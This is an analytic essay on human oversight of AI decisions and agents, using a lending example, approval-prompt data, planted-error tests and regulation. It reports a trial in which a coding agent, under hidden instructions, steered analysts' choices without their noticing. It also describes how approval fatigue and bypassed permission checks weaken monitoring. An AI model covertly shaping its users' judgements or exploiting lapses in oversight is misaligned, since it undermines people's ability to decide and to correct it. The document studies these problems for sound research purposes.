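8. Ask for the officer's own answer first in a sample of files, and extend this only if it improves the final decisions. The 2021 result was encouraging, but the 2026 experiment with doctors and students found no benefit.
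9. Use general AI training and personal accountability only alongside other measures. Training has failed to prevent errors in at least one trial, and accountability may make officers more cautious about overriding the model when they should.

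## Reviewing the work of AI agents

An officer who checks a loan recommendation has one answer to accept or reject. An AI agent gives her far more to check because it carries out a whole task and chooses each step as it goes. It can open files, run programs and send messages. Our lender might have an agent process an application, from reading the payslip to drafting the letter, or study five years of loans and advise whether to relax the income rule. A person then approves individual steps, the finished product or both.

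If the agent took 40 actions per application and asked permission for each, officers would have to answer 400,000 prompts for 10,000 applications (these figures are invented). At five seconds per prompt, that would take about 556 hours, more than the 500 hours the lender needs to review each application for three minutes. Five seconds is also too short to consider whether an action should be allowed.

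Many of an agent's choices also have no single right answer. To study the income rule, the agent has to decide what counts as a default, which years to include and which borrowers to compare, and competent analysts could disagree about each. The formula for whether review helps works only for recommendations that are either right or wrong, so it doesn't apply here. Yet these choices could determine whether the lender relaxes the rule for thousands of later applicants.

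The reviewer sees much of the work through the agent's account of it, such as its plan and closing summary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers have to check the agent's actions as well as its code. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), researchers know little about whether people who review the code carefully look as closely at the actions.

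Asking reviewers how carefully they check is not a reliable way to find out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which developers' behaviour did not match their stated intentions. They looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Experts who use AI agents usually assume that they still make the important decisions themselves, according to *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what caused what.

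The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to assess whether an advisory service had made the farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, then advise the board whether to expand or end the service. The board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists the decisions the analysts faced.

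| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time (difference-in-differences) | Levels of productivity, with statistical adjustment |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled in the service | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Expand the service | End it |

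For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that no participant suspected the agent's position had been set in advance.

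On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Coin flips determined which option the agent favoured, so without any influence the analysts would have matched it about half the time. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

The agent gave its view first on 77% of the decisions, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. On 39%, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But the agent also influenced analysts who had already taken a side. They switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

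The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it, but a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the agent had no effect (p = 0.069).

The earlier choices may have mattered more. The researchers used only the agent's assigned positions on those four choices to predict whether it would recommend expanding or ending the service, and they were right 82% of the time. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the explanation is plausible. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), another Chinese article, each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to put it on the other side of the board's threshold.

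Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The other 85% may still have been aware of its influence. People explaining why they chose a method normally give the reason, not the name of whoever suggested it. But people can also misjudge what influenced them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents relied on altered asking prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it. Whether or not the analysts were aware of the influence, a manager who read their justifications could not have told how much of the reasoning came from the AI agent.

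### How far to trust the result

Fifty people made 200 analytical choices in total, enough to establish an effect as large as this one. They made only 50 final recommendations, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect there. The switching result is probably based on a few dozen decisions, because the agent usually gave its suggestion first. IT之家 also reports that experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how far people followed the agent, but with so few participants, the trial may have missed a modest benefit from experience.

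The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing the analysis with the most striking result, and a late plan gives less protection. The delay hardly matters for the 86%, which is a simple count and far from chance. It would matter more for a borderline result, but the researchers reported no significant effect on the final recommendation.

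The trial used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. The agent also had instructions to take a side, which agents in ordinary use don't have. Even without such instructions, agents can have a consistent preference. When the researchers removed them, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Because of the coin flips, the agent pushed analysts in both directions, whereas in ordinary use it would push everyone the same way. If our lender, its auditor and its regulator all used the same agent, they could agree with one another and mistake that for independent confirmation.

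Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error and the 86% doesn't measure overreliance. An analyst without a strong view may sensibly accept a good argument. The agent may even have improved the work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with it and 55% of those done without it, and median times of 65 minutes with it and 90 without. But only 11 people worked without the agent, and 新智元 reports that they had chosen to, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

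The trial gives more reason to doubt that a report signed by an expert reflects the expert's independent judgement. A board that assumed it did would often be wrong, and a second reviewer who looked for mistakes would find nothing to correct. Before putting his name on an analysis, Turner, who writes about data analysis, wants to be able to explain why each choice suits the question and how the alternatives would change the conclusion. The researchers suggest that agents should present the best case for every option, or ask for the user's view first, which is a form of cognitive forcing.

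Our lender could go further by having an agent run all 16 analyses that are possible with four choices of two options each. If 15 of them supported relaxing the income rule, the choices would hardly matter, but if eight did, the board would know that its decision depended on judgement calls and could discuss them. The trial did not test any of these remedies.

### How people answer approval prompts

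Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", a gradual loss of attention to what one is approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate, like a low override rate, is not clear evidence of inattention, since most of the commands were probably safe.

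Anthropic therefore tested reviewers with a clearly dangerous command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run the dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which uses an AI model to judge each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

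The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the automated check. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often professionals catch a dangerous command in their own work. The fall during sessions is more informative. It matches earlier research, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, in which people paid less attention to warnings as they saw more of them.

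Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A rule that requires constant approval can leave less oversight than its drafters intended if users can turn off the prompts.

Software developer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but he points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

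### From approving to interrupting

People supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience.

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent run without approving any action | About 20% of sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
| Interrupted the agent while it worked | 5% of turns | About 9% of turns |

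Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. They fit that reading, but other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Newer users may approve every step mainly because the product was set up that way. Someone who approves each action also has less need to interrupt.

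Not every interruption is oversight. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users had enough help to continue alone. The data also don't show how many errors passed without an interruption.

Complex work seems to get less supervision than simple work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved to some degree in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

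Software is also unusually easy to supervise, because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. A loan officer has no such test for an AI's refusal of a loan, so she may have little to prompt her to interrupt. The shift to monitoring that seems to suit programmers could lead her to miss mistakes even while she is watching.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over in the rare and difficult cases. A developer who used to write code and now approves it practises less, knows the code less well and has more trouble spotting its faults. Beginners may never acquire the skill. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents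 Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay with a similar warning about the training of scientists.

On this view, the design of agents makes matters worse. The user has to pursue her own goal and check the agent's work for safety at the same time, while the agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them. Careless approvals can also mislead developers who take approval as a sign that the agent did well. These developers may then train the agent to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later reviews even more careless.

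This is a position paper, and its evidence is uneven. Much of it comes from older kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early studies such as one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. After their centres adopted AI, the Polish doctors found fewer growths without it than before. This fits the argument, but the doctors were not supervising agents. The decline among Anthropic's testers happened within a session, so it probably reflects fading attention, which a break might restore, rather than lost skill.

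One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts and leaves the user to keep track of a plan already under way. The interruption figures give the objection some support because they show that people change how they supervise, though not necessarily for the better. Another objection is that clearer explanations and fuller logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but explanations help only if the user reads them attentively, and no display can help someone who has been approving requests for hours or lacks the expertise to judge them.

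The paper proposes that employers schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the task without AI, and drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. It also proposes choosing reviewers who do not benefit when the work is approved. Most of these proposals come from research on other technologies, and the paper does not test them on people who review AI agents' work.

### Fewer checks in better places

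Mitchell and colleagues' view of approval prompts is closer to Anthropic's than their criticism of the industry suggests. They would let an agent do routine things without asking, group related actions so that a person can review them together, and save explicit approval for consequential steps. Anthropic opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action, and thinks the test should be whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from that position, but its data on prompts support the case against constant approval.

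The data also suggest that human checks might work better on plans than on single actions. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to perform a single action, but 39% of the plans they are asked to approve. Some of those users may have changed their minds about what they wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they caught a mistake. Still, people evidently engage more with a plan, perhaps because it describes the whole task and they see it while changes are easy to make.

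Judgement calls need a separate check from permission prompts. Better-placed prompts would not have helped the analysts in the coin-flip trial, because choosing between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost is not a dangerous action. Before the agent analyses the old loans, our lender could have it list the choices that might change the answer, with the options for each. An analyst could then record what she decided and why.

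For individual applications, the agent could read documents and do calculations without asking, and an officer could review each refusal before it goes out, with the payslip beside the draft letter. If the lender instead relied on officers to interrupt when something looked wrong, most refusals would go out without anyone considering them, and Article 22 of the GDPR would probably apply.

The officers would also need to remain able to judge applications themselves. If they handled one in 20 unaided, at an assumed 20 minutes each, that would take about 167 hours per 10,000 applications. One in 20 is a guess, because there is no good evidence on how much unaided work keeps a reviewer competent.

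## Testing whether human review works

A lender can send officers only the doubtful files and put the payslip on the same screen, but still not know whether their reviews reduce errors. It will most likely have the override rate, which can be the same whether the reviews are good or useless.

In an invented example, two offices of the same organization each review 2,000 cases. The model gets 200 of each office's cases wrong, and each office overrides 100 recommendations.

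| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs corrected, out of 200 | 80 | 10 |
| Right outputs spoiled, out of 1,800 | 20 | 90 |
| Errors left | 140 | 280 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 5% |
| False override rate | 1.1% | 5% |
| d′ | about 2.0 | 0 |

Office A removes 60 errors. Office B adds 80, and its officers would have done equally well by reversing 100 recommendations at random.

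The last row comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply it to people who check an AI's work:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 40% becomes −0.25 and 1.1% becomes −2.29. Office A therefore scores −0.25 + 2.29, or about 2.0. Office B's two rates are equal, so it scores 0, which means its officers can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

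The measure separates the ability to spot errors from the readiness to override. If Office A's officers became more suspicious, they might correct 120 wrong outputs and spoil 68 right ones. Their d′ would still be about 2.0, but they would leave 148 errors instead of 140. Under the theory's usual assumptions, they could not get below about 138 errors by changing how suspicious they are. Telling them to override more or less often would therefore barely help. They need better information or more skill.

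A high d′ doesn't guarantee that review helps. If the model got only 20 of the 2,000 cases wrong, reviewers with Office A's rates would correct 8 errors and introduce 22 new ones.

### Finding out which outputs were wrong

All of this assumes the lender knows which 200 outputs were wrong. It learns about some bad approvals when borrowers default, but a refused applicant never gets the chance to show whether she would have repaid.

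One way round this is to have experts decide a sample of files again. At Office A, the lender could:

1. Save the model's recommendation and the officer's decision for all 2,000 files.
2. Select all 100 overrides, plus a random 380 of the 1,900 files on which the officer agreed with the model.
3. Hide the recommendation, the decision and the officer's name, and mix the files together.
4. Have two experienced officers from elsewhere decide each file separately, and a third settle any disagreement.
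5. Multiply the missed errors in the random sample by five, because it covers a fifth of the agreed files.

The experts would confirm 80 of the overrides and find about 24 missed errors. That implies 120 missed errors in total, and a catch rate of 80 out of 200, or 40%. Because of chance in the sample, the true rate could be from about 33% to 51%.

The estimate also depends heavily on the experts' judgment. If they wrongly marked 3% of correct outputs as errors, they would add about 53 false cases to the count of missed errors, and the catch rate would appear to be 32%. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, acknowledges a similar limit because it counts outputs as correct when they match human coders' labels, some of which may be wrong. The lender should at least report how often its two experts disagreed, although that won't reveal a prejudice they both share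 with the model.

With planted cases, the lender knows the right answer in advance. It could take the file of a past borrower who repaid, remove her identifying details, and change her recorded income from €2,650 to €2,300 so that the model recommends refusal. The payslip in the file still shows €2,650, and an officer who spots the mismatch has caught the error. The ICO's *Human review*, an audit guide from Britain's data protection regulator, suggests a similar test called "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

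The test also needs correct files, or an officer could get full marks by overriding every recommendation. For this reason, Peh and colleagues put true but surprising statements beside the planted errors. A lender could include an applicant with an odd work history whom the model rightly recommends. Peh and colleagues insert the errors with ordinary code because the AI model refused when told to state a falsehood, and its output sometimes included the reason, which revealed the planted error. They work for an institute that is developing a commercial test, and have tried it mostly on simulated candidates, but the methods borrowed here are much older.

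A test with planted errors measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that were planted. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A human loan officer may also spot a wrong salary more easily than a missing debt, in which case a lender that planted only wrong salaries would overestimate how well its officers catch errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, likewise warns that tests with planted defects can overstate how many real defects people detect.

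The third method is random assignment, in which the model alone decides a random half of the applications and officers review the rest. Suppose the lender approves 4,000 of the 5,000 applications in each half, and 240 borrowers default in the unreviewed half and 200 in the reviewed half. Since the two halves were alike and the same number of people got loans, the officers probably chose better borrowers. If the officers had approved only 3,500 people, fewer defaults might just mean that they were stricter. Even with 10,000 applications, though, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in the default rate runs from about zero to two percentage points.

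The lender would also have to wait months or years to see which borrowers default. It can get a quicker answer by having experts judge a sample of decisions from both halves without knowing which half each came from. *Counting the Bandages* recommends this kind of blind audit of finished work.

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR would apply to refusals in the half of the files that no officer reviews. The lender could avoid this by having officers decide every file and hiding the model's recommendation on a random half. But that trial would test whether the model helps the officers, not whether the officers improve on the model.

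### How much a test of 60 errors can tell

If officers catch 24 of 60 planted errors, the catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 28% to 52%. The lender can rule out that its review catches three quarters of such errors or almost none. If the officers catch 30 of 60 the following year, after a training course, the lender can't conclude that the course worked. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many errors, so 96 caught out of 240 would give about 34% to 46%. These intervals treat each file as independent. If two officers handled all 60, the result would be a poor guide to how their colleagues would do.

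A clean record on a short test is weak evidence that an officer rarely changes correct outputs. By the standard calculation that Peh and colleagues use, an officer who leaves ten out of ten correct files alone could still have a false override rate of up to 26%. She would need a clean record on 29 correct files to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, and on 299 to show that it is below 1%. At Office A, review stops helping once officers wrongly change 4.4% of correct outputs (80 out of 1,800), so a test with 60 errors and ten correct files couldn't establish whether review helps.

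### Rare errors, and officers who know about the test

If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, experts have to re-decide about 6,000 files to find 60 natural errors. Planting errors is faster, but it can change how people search. Research on visual search has found that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Officers who find errors in 60 of 300 test files will soon expect an error in every five files, and may catch more than they do in their ordinary work.

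The lender could instead plant one error in every 100 files. Ten officers who each read 100 files a week would then see 60 planted errors between them in six weeks. Even this would double the error rate they see, from 1% to 2%.

Officers may also check more carefully when they know someone is watching. A reasonable compromise is to tell them that planted files will appear during the year, but not when. Comparing an announced test with a hidden one can also help explain why officers miss errors. If they catch 70% of errors in the announced test and 40% in the hidden one, they can do the job, and the lender should look at their time and incentives. If they catch 40% in both, they probably lack information or skill.

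Planting errors in real people's files is much harder to justify than using fictional or old ones. A test file must never lead to a real refusal, a letter or an entry at a credit agency, so the software has to withdraw it before the decision takes effect. A hospital should plant wrong advice only in archived cases, because a doctor might follow it when treating a current patient. The officers should know that their employer runs such tests and what it does with the results. If the lender disciplines officers over a handful of planted files, it will punish some of them for bad luck, and the rest will learn to look for planted files.

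### Officers who change as they use the model

A single test can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring four effects of giving people an algorithm's advice. These invented figures illustrate the four effects.

| Officers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never used the model | 80% |
| Use it for the first time | 88% |
| Have used it for six months | 83% |
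| Have used it for six months, then lose it | 77% |

The immediate effect is a gain of eight percentage points. Habituation reduces that gain by five points, leaving an overall gain of three. The officers have also become three points worse at deciding alone, which Wang and Baiocchi call a negative skilling effect.

A trial that randomly shows or hides the recommendation for each file mixes these effects. Every officer sees recommendations less often than in normal use. If officers grow careless only when advice is always there, the trial will make the model look more helpful than it is.

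Wang and Baiocchi would assign officers, rather than files, to work with or without the model. Some officers always have the model, some never do, some start using it at different dates, and some stop at different dates. With five time periods there are ten such patterns, so the test needs at least ten officers, and many more for a precise result. A small lender could instead repeat a planted test every few months, although it couldn't be sure whether a change came from habit or something else, such as a busier season.

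### What to record between tests

Tests are occasional, so the lender also needs everyday records that can alert it to a problem.

| Record | Warning sign | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Many reviews too short to read a payslip | The files are simple |
| Documents opened | Officers approve without opening any | Someone has already checked them |
| Agreement by group | Officers overturn refusals mostly for locals | The groups' files differ |
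| First answer and final decision | Officers usually give way when the model disagrees | The model is usually right |
| Reason for each override | The same phrase appears every time | The model has a recurring fault |

The record of documents opened may be the most informative. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, wrong figures got through 16 reviews, and in none of them had the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error. Reviewers looked up such a line in 20 other reviews and corrected the figure each time. The experiment used prompted reviews of AI-drafted briefs, not loan officers at work, so the result is only a hint, but a lender can easily check for the same pattern in its own planted errors.

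A survey of how much officers trust the model is a poor substitute for these records. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. They conclude that neither trust nor simple agreement shows whether people do this. They also found that researchers use many different measures, which makes results hard to compare, and that 20 of the studies tested novices. A lender therefore can't use a published catch rate and has to measure its own.

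The ICO guide asks organisations to write a test plan with the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. If the lender sets these before the test, it can't decide afterwards that 40% was good enough. The guide also suggests a fallback, such as switching to manual decisions, if reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the whole system.

### Who should answer for a failed review

If Office B fails its test, the lender could blame the officers. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* is the best-known argument for holding people higher up responsible instead. Of the 41 policies in Green's survey, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that staff could use their discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human input. None required a test before launch of how well people and the algorithm worked together.

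Green uses two American cases to show how such policies create false security and shift the blame. Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk of reoffending, in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score that is not allowed to change any sentence is useless, because it can improve sentences only by changing some of them. Green argues that if the court doubted the score's accuracy, it should have kept the score out of sentencing until it was more accurate. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detectives, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

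Some critics object to police facial recognition even when it is accurate, because of the surveillance it makes possible. Tests of human reviewers cannot resolve this objection. Even if reviewers caught every false match, the objection would remain, and the system would be harder to oppose.

Green wants to replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing that:

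- the use is not one that should be banned outright
- the decision doesn't depend too much on individual circumstances
- the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for what is at stake
- experiments, first with lay people and then with the staff who would use it, show that people can oversee it and decide better with it.

The agency would also plan how to monitor its staff afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the case before the algorithm could be used. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way.

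The proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, who can also change it. Its weakness is that if the algorithm is untrustworthy or the decision needs a lot of discretion, Green would leave the decision mainly to people unless research shows that the algorithm helps. That is safe only if people decide well, and most of the bail judges and Swedish caseworkers did worse than the algorithms they overrode. Public approval also works better for a city council than for a private lender, though the lender's board could demand the same written justification from its managers.

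Responsibility can also become unclear inside the organisation. When Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for documenting oversight on a hiring system, they found that the system had two official overseers, each of whom might leave the job to the other. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. Our lender could, for example, name the manager who must suspend either routine review or the model if the catch rate falls below a set level.

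### Whether the law should require tests

In 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, Walter proposed making such tests compulsory for every high-risk use. They would form part of the conformity assessment, the check that a system must pass before it goes on the market. The simplest tests would compare the results of human oversight with what would have happened without it. Walter went further in The Parliament Magazine, calling for randomised controlled trials.

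Walter and Green both want evidence that human oversight works before anyone relies on it. Both also reject abandoning oversight altogether, although Walter presents Green as supporting that. They differ mainly over who decides, since Walter would make the test part of product approval and Green wants a democratic vote.

Walter's two pieces also suggest different responses to a failed test. The policy brief would limit or prohibit the human oversight, while the article would bar a system whose biases people can't correct. The lender should stop the routine reviews if officers add errors to a good model, and stop using the model if it is bad and they can't correct it.

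The Act as adopted doesn't require tests of this kind. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* sets out the practical objections to requiring them. Good tests take money and people who know how to run experiments. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it isn't clear whether an organisation should test again after every software update or change of staff. For some aims, such as fairness, experts don't agree on what the right answer is. Small firms would find these problems hardest to deal with.

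The alternative is a checklist covering, for example, whether reviewers have had training and whether the system has a stop button. A checklist takes little effort, but Office A and Office B could both pass it. The paper suggests combining the two methods, with an experiment only where the checklist gives no clear answer. That would miss Office B, whose checklist looks clear. It would be safer to require tests based on how many people a system affects and how badly it could hurt them.

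Our lender can afford this test. If two experts each spend ten minutes on 480 files, they need 160 hours, which costs €6,400 at €40 an hour, compared with €20,000 for reviewing 10,000 applications. Testing is harder for a lender with 300 applications a year and a 5% error rate, because it has only 15 errors a year to study. If its officers caught six of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%.

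Small lenders could share a set of planted files supplied by the model's provider or by a regulator, but their own officers would still have to take the test. A conformity assessment happens before the sale, so the provider can't test the people who will review the files or their workload.

Guidance alone may not be enough. In a draft impact assessment published in May, ICO (2026) noted evidence that British organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. An inspector could find the worst cases fairly quickly by giving each office 60 files with planted errors and 300 correct files to review. At three minutes a file, the test would take 18 hours of officers' time at each office. Office A would catch about 24 of the errors and wrongly change three or four correct files, while Office B would catch about three and wrongly change 15.
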